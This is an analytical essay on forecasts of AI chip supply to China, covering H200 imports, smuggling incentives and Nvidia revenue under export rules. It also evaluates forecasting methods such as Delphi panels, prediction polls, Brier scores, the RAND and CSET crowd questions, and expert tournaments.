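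Beijing was the main obstacle. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because China had not yet approved their import to the mainland. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should use Chinese chips to run their models. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

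Nvidia then stopped shipping. Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason. Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of selling to China, had left as chief executive five days earlier. By the end of the month, The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported that he was back, so the halt may not be permanent.

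There is no public count of the H200s that reached mainland China, but two rough calculations give similar totals. If all ten approved companies received 10,000 each, the total would be 100,000. Nvidia recorded at most $3.3 billion of Hopper sales to China in the two quarters to October, which would buy 60,000 to 83,000 chips at the 2025 price of $40,000 to $55,000. By either estimate, legal imports were about a tenth of the cap.

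A stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would cost $24 billion at $40,000 each, more than seven times the sales Nvidia recorded. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the chips as sales to China, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong. If the chips exist and Chinese companies already own them, China has about 700,000 H200s when counted by ownership, nearly four-fifths of the cap, but only 100,000 when counted by location. How accurate Grunewald's import forecast looks therefore depends heavily on which count is used.

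His total may still be accurate. With 100,000 H200s and the expected 128,000 B300-equivalents from other sources, China would acquire a total of 154,000 B300-equivalents, barely inside the interval. But Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output converts to about 230,000 B300-equivalents, compared with the 80,000 implied by Grunewald's 25%. Using the higher figure raises the total to just over 300,000, which would make the forecast almost exactly right, but only because two large errors cancelled out.

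### How much one miss can show

One miss is weak evidence against a 70% forecast, but it should shift a reader's opinion somewhat. If a rival forecaster had given the cap a 30% chance, and a reader had trusted the two equally beforehand, the reader should now favour the rival by 7 to 3, because the outcome had a probability of 70% on the rival's numbers and 30% on Grunewald's. If Grunewald then gave a similar event a 70% chance, the rival gave it 30%, and it happened, the reader should trust them equally again.

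Readers can check the reasoning behind the 70% forecast without waiting for more outcomes. Even if Washington had been certain to license the chips and Nvidia had been certain to supply them, a 70% chance overall would require a 70% chance that Beijing would allow imports on that scale.

The evidence available at the time makes 70% look too high, though it consists of only one precedent and one press report. In 2025, Beijing's instruction not to buy the H20 left about 700,000 of the approved chips idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. In December, Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* relayed a report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on H200 imports, tied to purchases of domestic chips.

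Optimism was also reasonable, because the H200 was far faster than the H20 and Chinese companies were short of compute. The Institute for Progress had relied on the same shortage when it predicted that import bans wouldn't last. Beijing kept its limits despite the shortage, but it let in some chips, so the Institute was partly right that the restrictions would narrow.

A list of branches can also leave out a product that turns out to be important. A forecast that considers only the H200, for example, would miss the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of these cards. Their total list price is over $35 billion, more than ten times Nvidia's recorded Hopper sales to China over the two quarters to October. The orders may not all be delivered, and Beijing blocked a similar card in 2025.

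### Smuggling when imports stop

Each branch needs its own forecast of smuggling, because a change in legal supply changes the demand for smuggled chips. A ban on legal imports leaves the underlying demand for AI chips in place, so a model that sets smuggling at a fixed proportion of legal imports would wrongly predict that a ban ends smuggling. Past data could appear to support such a model, because legal imports and smuggling both tend to grow when demand for AI chips grows.

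If Beijing or Washington stops legal imports of H200s, it is more plausible that some buyers turn to smugglers than that smuggling falls in proportion to legal imports. Suppose companies want 890,000 of the chips. If they replace 10% of the lost imports with smuggled chips, smuggling rises by 89,000. A model that sets smuggling at 10% of legal imports would instead predict a fall from 89,000 to zero.

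Prices in 2026 support the second model. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, in mainland China by the end of October, three times its price a year earlier. A rack of B300s sold for about $2.8 million in China that month and $600,000 elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. A smuggler could therefore make up to $2.2 million per rack before paying for transport and intermediaries.

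High prices increase the incentive to smuggle, but they do not necessarily mean that more chips are being smuggled, because a fall in smuggling would also push prices up. Enforcement became stricter at the same time, and TechRadar reports that Nvidia cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half during the year.

The B30A model correctly treats smuggling as lower after approval, since it assumes 4% smuggling under a ban and adds none once sales are approved. But it probably overstates the drop, because some buyers would still want the full B300 even if they could buy the B30A legally. In Grunewald's branch with almost no imports, an additional 89,000 smuggled H200s would raise the central total from 128,000 to 151,000 B300-equivalents and remove most of the gap at the bottom of his interval.

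### Lost revenue under the data-centre rule

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which cites TechCrunch. That is 10% to 14% of annual revenue if every quarter matches the October quarter. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that export controls put up to 10% of Nvidia's total revenue at risk, according to *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*, an article on a German investor site.

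Jefferies' range is equivalent to 830,000 to 1.2 million B300s at about $53,000 each, the chip's reported price in 2025. This is somewhat too high, because data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment. Even half as many chips would provide more compute than Grunewald expected China to acquire in total in 2026. The rule on rentals may therefore matter more to Chinese companies than the H200 decision did.

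The loss could also extend beyond Chinese demand. World Journal's *Nvidia終止對中銷售H200 川普政府25%晶片抽成沒了* quotes export-control lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens as saying that large data centres will have to prove they don't serve Chinese customers. Those that can't may switch to other companies' chips.

Kress replied on 17 November that the rule would not affect Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its new chips. UDN's *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡* reports that she gave more detail on 1 December. Some large cloud companies had planned to rent capacity to Chinese customers, but most told Nvidia they could reassign it. After taking the rule into account, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next financial year from 70% to 75%, and Kress said demand would still exceed supply.

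The two positions depend on how large that excess demand is. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 units and customers want 120, including 12 for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Without those 12, customers still want 108, and Nvidia sells all 100. If customers had wanted only 105, including the same 12, it would sell 93. Jefferies estimated the demand that Nvidia might lose, which becomes lost revenue only if the remaining customers want less than Nvidia can make.

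Nvidia has a reason to reassure investors, and the higher growth forecast doesn't prove that the rule costs nothing, since the forecast might have risen further without the rule. There are signs that other users are taking the chips, but sellers have to look for them. Singh, citing CNBC, reports that sellers were seeking new buyers for chips originally meant for data centres with Chinese clients. Kress acknowledged that higher borrowing costs were making smaller cloud companies reconsider how much they could afford to build. If many of them cut their orders, the excess demand could disappear and Jefferies could be right about the revenue. Chinese companies would lose access to the compute in either case.

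## What expert panels and forecasting crowds have predicted

Grunewald's estimate of a 70% chance that H200 imports would reach the cap was one person's judgement. Organisations that want a probability for such an event often ask a group instead, either chosen experts or anyone willing to take part, and combine the answers.

### How a group makes a forecast

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for a military problem, according to *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook from OTexts. A facilitator recruits a panel of experts, sends them questions, and collects their forecasts and reasons. The facilitator gives the panel a summary of the answers, and the experts revise their own. After one or more further rounds, the facilitator combines the final forecasts. The experts usually don't know who gave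 which answer, so a senior colleague's view carries no extra weight.

Suppose five experts put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%. The expert at 90% may know something important, and the others may raise their estimates after reading that expert's reasons. But the experts could also each move halfway to the median of 30% just to fit in, which would give 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 60%. Their estimates would then be closer together even though no one had learned anything.

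Delphi's inventors weren't sure how much to claim for it. According to Dayé (2018), they first saw it as a technique, then as a scientific method, and later as a tool. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critical review that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) urged people not to use Delphi until experiments had established its principles.

Crowd platforms let many more people take part than Delphi panels do, and put more emphasis on measuring each person's accuracy. *Modernizing defense through crowdsourcing* distinguishes prediction polls, in which participants state probabilities, from prediction markets, in which they trade. Polling platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open let participants read one another's comments and update their forecasts at any time. The platform then takes a simple or weighted average of the forecasts, usually giving more weight to people who have been accurate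 before.

In a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Prices are less reliable for distant events because buyers have to tie up their money. At 5% interest, a guaranteed dollar in four years is worth only 82 cents today, so the price could understate the probability unless the market pays interest on deposits.

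| Method | Who takes part | What they see | How their answers are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | A small panel of experts | The group's answers and reasons, between rounds | Median or average of the last round |
| Prediction poll | Anyone who joins the platform | Other people's comments, and often the crowd's forecast | Average, often weighted by past accuracy |
| Prediction market | Anyone willing to trade | The current price | Trading sets the price |
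| Expert survey | Invited experts | Usually only the questions | Median, or the share giving each answer |

Experts and forecasting crowds can overlap. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* profiles Lennart Heim, who researched AI compute at RAND and was also one of the best forecasters on its public platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports that the platform collected 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions in 2024, from people in 66 countries. A group of 50 "Pro Forecasters", chosen for their past accuracy, consistently did better than the rest that year. The initiative has since ended, but its questions remain in a public archive.

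### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far probabilities were from what happened. For a single yes-or-no question it is:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better.

For example, a forecaster gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.16. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

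Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Stating 100% to appear confident gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.30.

The score also explains why a crowd's average forecast beats its typical member. If the event doesn't happen, the five experts above have an average squared error of 0.222, while their average forecast of 38% has a squared error of 0.144. If it does happen, the figures are 0.462 and 0.384. The gap is 0.078 either way because it equals the variance of the five forecasts. The same relationship holds for any group, however little its members know, so it doesn't show that a crowd will beat an outside expert.

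For questions with several possible answers, forecasters often add up the squared errors for all the answers, which gives a score between 0 and 2. RAND's platform also publishes a relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster with the crowd on the same questions. A negative relative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the crowd.

### RAND's lithography questions

In October 2024, RAND asked its forecasting crowd whether China would be able to make its own lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The answer affects how many AI chips China can make at home. Chinese foundries can make chips like Huawei's Ascends with immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but they still import these machines from ASML. Export controls have kept all extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer circuits, out of China.

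| | DUV question | EUV question |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Before 1 January 2026 | Before 1 January 2030 |
| Minimum speed | 140 wafers an hour | 90 wafers an hour |
| Crowd's final forecast of Yes | 37% | 45% |

The forecasts come from two 2024 RAND Forecasting Initiative questions, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* and *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines*. The speeds they specified are roughly half those of ASML's latest models, and machines used only for research, prototypes or demonstrations didn't count. Forecasting closed on 30 November 2024. RAND told participants that it wouldn't score their answers, so they had less reason than usual to take care.

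Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow who developed the questions, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative in an interview that she planned to compare the crowd with RAND analysts. RAND published the results in *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*, which compares crowd forecasting with a Delphi panel. ThinkTankWeekly's short summary, published under the same title (2026), dates the report to May 2026 and describes the Delphi group as "slightly more accurate".

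Only the DUV question could support that verdict, because the EUV deadline was more than three years away when the report appeared. The answer to the DUV question was almost certainly no. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a DUV machine from the Chinese company Yuliangsheng, which aimed to start mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

With that outcome, the crowd's final forecast of 37% has a Brier score of 0.137. The panel could have beaten the crowd by at most that amount, and only by forecasting 0%. The panel's lead also depends on the day chosen for the comparison. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows the crowd at 25% in early November 2024, so it moved away from the right answer in its last few weeks. The table shows how three possible panel forecasts would compare.

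| Panel's forecast of Yes | Panel's score | Compared with the crowd's final 37% (0.137) | Compared with the crowd's earlier 25% (0.063) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.123 | Better by 0.014 | Worse by 0.060 |
| 30% | 0.090 | Better by 0.047 | Worse by 0.028 |
| 20% | 0.040 | Better by 0.097 | Better by 0.023 |

Any panel forecast between 25% and 37% would have beaten the final crowd and lost to the earlier one.

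One question also can't show which method is better. If the panel gave the machine a 30% chance, it gave the actual outcome, No, a 70% chance, compared with the crowd's 63%. A reader who had trusted the two equally should then favour the panel by only about 53% to 47%. Even if the panel had been certain of No, the reader's trust in it should rise only to 61%.

The two groups may not have been fully independent either. RAND had opened the platform to its own staff in September 2024, a month before the lithography questions appeared, so some of the crowd may have been the panel's colleagues. ThinkTankWeekly reports that both groups identified similar factors. This is weak evidence that the methods lead to the same reasoning, because in her interview Dang had already suggested what the crowd should consider, including Chinese companies hiring foreign engineers, copying foreign machines or forming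 joint ventures.

### Is 45% by 2030 plausible for EUV?

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* predicts much slower progress than the crowd did. The group used ASML's history to estimate how long each step should take. EUV took 23 years to go from the start of commercial development in 1997 to TSMC's first 5-nanometre production with the machines in 2020. The group added 23 years to two possible starting dates for China's effort, 2015 and 2021, which puts the same milestone at 2038 or 2044.

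The second method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML one. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese government project had a prototype that could produce EUV light but not working chips. The AI Futures Project considers the prototype similar to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before commercial 5-nanometre production.

| Milestone | From the start of the industry's effort | From the current machine |
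|---|---|---|
| Commercial 7-nanometre production with Chinese immersion DUV | 2032 to 2038 | 2033 to 2036 |
| Commercial 5-nanometre production with Chinese EUV | 2038 to 2044 | 2037 to 2039 |

These milestones are harder to reach than RAND's, which concerned machines that could process wafers quickly, not large-scale chip production. For DUV, the difference in wording could explain much of the gap. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, but TSMC began commercial 7-nanometre production only in 2018, so China might meet a milestone like RAND's many years before it reached the AI Futures Project's.

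Differences in wording explain less of the gap between the EUV forecasts. ASML began shipping its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, only three years before TSMC's 5-nanometre production. Making the AI Futures Project's dates three years earlier gives 2034 to 2041, still after RAND's deadline. The outcome to which the crowd gave a 45% chance would therefore require China to move much faster than ASML did.

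It might, because Chinese engineers know which designs worked and can therefore avoid ASML's dead ends, such as its early attempt to make EUV light from xenon. The project also employs former ASML staff and has salvaged parts from older ASML machines. China's main chip fund plans to invest $48 billion in its latest phase.

But Chinese toolmakers have less experienced suppliers and reluctant customers. A toolmaker improves its machines by having chipmakers run real wafers through them, and Chinese chipmakers prefer ASML's machines wherever they can get them. SMEE, China's older lithography company, built a prototype of a simpler DUV machine in 2011 and still hasn't sold it commercially. The AI Futures Project's dates are also based on a single company's history, so their narrow ranges overstate their certainty.

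The bank UBS is closer to the AI Futures Project on EUV. TrendForce (2026) reports that UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade. UBS expects high-volume production of immersion DUV machines within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* suggests that DUV machines could come sooner, but DUV also includes older machines without immersion, which would not count toward RAND's question.

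Memory, not lithography, was probably the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026, so even a correct DUV forecast would not be enough to forecast China's compute.

### Foretell and the 2021 controls

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, ran an earlier crowd project called Foretell. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), CSET began with three scenarios for the AI industry and technology tensions between the United States and China. The scenarios were too broad to forecast directly, so the project looked for measurable signs that one or another was coming true. The crowd forecast these signs, which included American chip exports to China, Chinese imports of chipmaking tools and new export controls on Chinese companies.

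RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020) asked how many of five named companies would face new American controls in 2021. The five included the memory makers CXMT and YMTC but not SMIC or Fujian Jinhua, which were already subject to controls. A company counted if the Federal Register showed that BIS had added it to the Entity List, or if the press reported that the Commerce Department had told the chip industry that the company was subject to controls on military users.

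| Number of companies | Crowd's final forecast | Simple base rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 61% |
| One | 21% | 30% |
| Two or more | 15% | 9% |

The answer was none. Adding the squared errors gives the 88 forecasters a score of 0.36² + 0.21² + 0.15², or 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 2. Giving each answer a one-third chance would have scored 0.67.

But the crowd's score was only 0.06 better than that of a simple calculation. The United States had put two large Chinese chipmakers under export controls in the three years from 2018 to 2020. When forecasting closed on 1 April 2021, nine months of the year were left, and at that rate the average for those months would be 0.5 companies. That average gives the base rates in the last column, which score 0.25.

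In a companion question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020), 63 forecasters predicted what share of the leading chip toolmakers' 2021 revenue would come from China. They gave the correct range a 44% chance.

The chipmaker question covered only controls on named companies. In October 2022, nine months after the year the question covered, BIS restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China. A similar question about 2022 would have missed the main effect of that rule, because the rule was not limited to listed companies.

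### New American controls in 2025

RAND's crowd later forecast whether the United States would introduce new or wider controls in 2025 on advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing, or model weights. The crowd put the chance at 10% about three weeks before the end of the year, according to a participant's copy of RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. That was 45 points lower than on 9 May, when the participant last forecast, so the crowd must have been at about 55% then.

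The scores for each possible answer would be:

| Forecast of Yes | Score if the answer was No | Score if the answer was Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd in May: 55% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Crowd in December: 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| The participant, all year: 34% | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The crowd's 10% forecast suggests that by December most forecasters expected the question to resolve No. The hardest change to classify is the September rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms, which BIS suspended in November. Depending on the criteria, it could count as a wider control on chips, a rule about companies, or a temporary change.

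If the answer was No, the crowd's last forecast looks excellent, but the crowd made it when little was left to predict. If the crowd's forecast fell steadily from 55% to 10%, its average score over the whole period would be about 0.12, almost the same as that of the participant who stayed at 34%. The useful forecast for someone planning chip purchases in May was the 55% one, which meant only that a new control was about as likely as not.

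The RAND Forecasting Initiative also lists another participant's relative Brier score on this question. The score was 0.286, so this participant was much less accurate than the crowd. The next-largest gap among the participant's ten listed scores was 0.045. A relative score doesn't show whether the event happened, since a forecaster can do worse than the crowd either way.

The question also covered only tighter controls. In July 2025 Washington promised to license the H20, and about two weeks after the question closed, BIS eased its policy on the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 decision as part of a shift from keeping such chips out of China to managing China's access to them. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted no tightening and still missed the change that mattered more for Chinese compute.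 It would have been better to ask separately about new restrictions, relaxed ones and the amount of compute each affected.

### When no one can settle the answer

A crowd's forecasts can be scored only if someone can determine what happened. Metaculus annulled a question about controlled chips reaching China, closing it without an answer, so nobody received a score.

Forecasting questions about smuggling are especially hard to word. Suppose a platform asked whether at least 100,000 controlled chips would be smuggled into China in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 216,000, so the answer would be Yes if published estimates were enough. The answer would probably be No if the platform required proof that each chip had arrived, because much of the evidence consists of allegations or involves chips whose location nobody has established. The meaning of "controlled" can also change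 while a question is open, as it did when the H20 came under a licence requirement in April 2025.

Questions about technology can have the same problem. The AI Futures Project criticises a Metaculus question on when China will make EUV equipment because the answer depends on what counts as a "fully functional EUV lithography machine". A single prototype might be enough, or the machine might have to be one that a chipmaker can use in production. ASML had early EUV machines in 2006, but commercial production with EUV didn't begin until 2019, so the choice of definition could move the answer by more than a decade.

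RAND's minimum number of wafers per hour makes its questions clearer, but a Chinese company may not publish that number or may exaggerate it. Forecasting platforms can avoid this problem by asking only about things that are easy to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that earlier tournaments run for American intelligence agencies did this and neglected questions that policymakers needed answered. Nvidia's reported revenue from China, for example, would be easy to check, while the number of chips Chinese companies use would be more relevant but much harder to measure.

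### Surveys of experts

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly polls leading economists, asked them whether export controls would raise China's presence in the chip industry. With answers weighted by confidence, 63% agreed or strongly agreed.

The centre asks each economist to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and weights the answers by these ratings. If two economists agree with a statement, giving ratings of 9 and 3, and a third disagrees, giving a rating of 8, the weighted share that agrees is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The unweighted share is 67%.

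The 63% measures agreement among the economists, not the probability they assign to a larger Chinese presence. If every economist put that probability at 55%, all of them might agree, and the poll would report 100%. The economists could also have different outcomes in mind. One might expect Chinese factories to make more chips than they would have without the controls, while another might expect them only to supply a larger share of a smaller Chinese market. The poll therefore shows which side of the debate more economists support, but it can't be used to calculate a Brier score.

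CSET's 2021 survey of seven chip experts had a similar weakness because it asked when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry without tying this to a particular machine or level of sales. The experts also rated skilled people as the most important thing Chinese toolmakers lacked. This is a useful judgement about why progress is slow, but it doesn't predict timing.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also produces testable forecasts, because it asks experts dated, measurable questions like those on crowd platforms. LEAP (2025) surveyed 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists and 60 economists, alongside 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. All three groups answered the same questions, so their accuracy can be compared later. The questions included whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and how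 far AI would spread through scientific research by 2030. These outcomes may affect demand for chips, but the forecasts don't cover which countries will have them.

The table sorts the main predictions by whether an outcome could prove them wrong.

| Prediction | Can it be tested? |
|---|---|
| RAND's crowd: 45% chance of a Chinese EUV machine before 2030 | Yes, in January 2030, if the machine's speed is known |
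| Foretell: 64% chance of no new controls on five chipmakers in 2021 | Yes, and none came |
| UBS: high-volume immersion DUV machines in two to five years | Partly; it has dates but no probability |
| AI Futures Project: commercial EUV chip production in the late 2030s | Partly; the milestone is clear but it has no probability |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, in March 2026: "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030 | Only after defining "pre-commercial", which could describe ASML's machines from 2006 to 2019 |
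| ASML's chief executive, in 2024: China is 10 to 15 years behind | No; it is an opinion about the present gap |
| Clark Center: most economists expect controls to raise China's presence | No; it is an opinion without a probability |

The economists' view could be tested if each of them gave a probability for a specific outcome, such as Chinese factories making at least 10% of the AI compute sold worldwide in 2030, according to a named set of sales data. To test whether the controls were responsible, pollsters would also need to ask what the share would be if Washington lifted them, though only the forecast for the policy Washington actually chose could be checked.

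## How far to trust experts whose accuracy is untested

Most people who publish forecasts about AI chips have never had their accuracy measured over many questions. Readers usually judge them by what they know, such as how factories stack memory or how BIS handles a licence application. This knowledge is useful, and outsiders can often check it, but an analyst can get every detail right and still be poor at judging how likely an event is.

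Expertise also helps more with some questions than others. Huawei's output next year depends mainly on memory stocks, yields and machines, which a chip specialist understands better than most people. Whether Washington will license a chip, or Beijing will let it in, depends on a few officials who may not have decided yet. Grunewald knows the chip market well, but the 70% chance he gave for H200 imports was largely a forecast of what the Chinese government would do.

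### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many questions had three possible outcomes. For example, a country's defence spending could rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, the experts did little or no better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance. Simple rules that predicted no change, or extended the recent trend, did better than the experts.

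Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from other fields, though both groups beat students who had read only a short briefing. How people reasoned mattered more than extra knowledge. Experts who drew on several competing explanations did better than those who explained everything with one big idea. For example, an analyst who believed that Beijing always puts chip independence first would have correctly expected it to discourage H20 purchases, but would not have expected it to later let in some of the much faster H200s.

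Tetlock then looked for people who were good at forecasting. In 2011, he and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year competition organised by IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how they picked the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, called them superforecasters, put them in teams and won. Tetlock concluded that a willingness to change one's mind predicted success better than expertise did. The superforecasters also beat the intelligence agencies' analysts, but part of that lead may have come from differences in how each group combined its members' forecasts.

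Most of those questions had answers within about a year. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters keep their advantage in technical fields like AI, over long periods, or for events unlike past ones. All three limits are relevant to export controls.

### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute compared experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Williams, who wrote about the tournament's biological questions with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar swaps the two numbers, which must be a slip, because 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey. The experts weren't representative of their fields, because the institute recruited some of them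 through organisations concerned with existential risk.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows some results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The first four rows give the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the last two give median forecasts.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
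|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| AI score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
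| CO₂ captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts expected more technical progress in every row, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between groups of participants weren't statistically significant.

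Both groups did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or numbers that changed slowly. Chinese chip imports have changed much more abruptly, so the trend rule should be easier to beat on those imports than on worldwide compute.

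One of the compute questions was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest training run of 2023 had already cost about $60 million, and expected such spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year. At those rates, the cost in 2024 would have been $80 million to $115 million, which is 2.3 to 3.3 times the superforecasters' median and 1.3 to 1.9 times the experts'. These ratios depend on a projection because the institute's summary gives no outcome for this question.

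The forecasters had a plausible reason to expect training costs to grow slowly. One team wrote that these costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another argument was that the older trend had already failed, since it implied an experiment costing at least $200 million in 2021, while GPT-3, a leading model of the period, had cost about $4.6 million. The experts began with higher estimates and lowered them during the discussion, so talking to the superforecasters probably made them less accurate. The tournament also asked about the price of computing, but neither that question nor the one about training costs concerned which countries would have the chips.

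Experts have continued to underestimate some kinds of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that closed in December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed.

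The same panel, LEAP, also forecast data-centre capacity, which is more closely tied to the supply of chips. The median expert expected the world's data centres of at least 100 MW to have a combined capacity of 92 GW by the end of 2030, up from 36 GW in 2024. The superforecasters expected 86 GW. Earlier this year, the AI Futures Project forecast 300 GW for AI compute alone by 2030. AI chips in smaller data centres are unlikely to explain a threefold gap, so at least one of these forecasts is probably badly wrong.

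### Why a short record says little

Suppose events of some kind happen 30% of the time. One forecaster always says 30% and another always says 10%. If k of n events happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by odds of:

odds = (0.3 ÷ 0.1)ᵏ × (0.7 ÷ 0.9)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each event that happens multiplies the odds by 3, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.78. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by an average of about 0.15 per question (0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln 0.78). The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 20 questions.

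| Events that happen, out of 20 | Odds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 to 1 for the forecaster who says 10% |
| 4 | 1.5 to 1 for the forecaster who says 30% |
| 6 | 22 to 1 for the forecaster who says 30% |
| 8 | 320 to 1 for the forecaster who says 30% |

Even 20 resolved questions can favour the worse of two forecasters. If 20 independent events each have a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% for each while a second says 10%, the first is right. About six of the events should happen, but there is an 11% chance that three or fewer will, and the record would then favour the second forecaster. If the second forecaster says 20% instead of 10%, it takes about 106 questions, on average, for the evidence to favour the first by 20 to 1. RAND's comparison of a crowd with a Delphi panel had one resolved question.

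Forecasters' track records on export controls also build up slowly. A forecaster who answers one question every six months about whether Washington will change its chip rules takes ten years to answer 20. An analyst could ask more questions about each decision, but the answers wouldn't be independent. The April 2025 letter on the H20, for example, affected Nvidia's China sales, its inventory and the demand for smuggled chips. Someone who had expected the letter might have been right about all three because of one good judgement.

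The tournament's four AI questions have the same problem. Multiplying the experts' advantage on each question gives odds of about 65 to 1 in their favour. But all four outcomes reflect AI improving faster than most people expected. If we treat them as one question and use each group's average probability, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the other group, the odds are only about 2.5 to 1.

### When forecasters agree

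Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence when they could be making the same mistakes. Suppose n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent estimates (3 ÷ 2.6). Averaging them reduces the typical error by only 7%, compared with 42% if they were independent. Adding more estimates with the same correlation barely helps, because even a very large number of them can't be equivalent to more than 1.25 independent estimates (1 ÷ 0.8).

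The three estimates of chip smuggling into China are linked. ChinaTalk's builds on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's reseller estimate uses CNAS's method and, for 2024, its ranges. If CNAS's range for chips per seller were double what it should be, all three estimates for 2024 would be about twice as high as they should be, and they would still agree.

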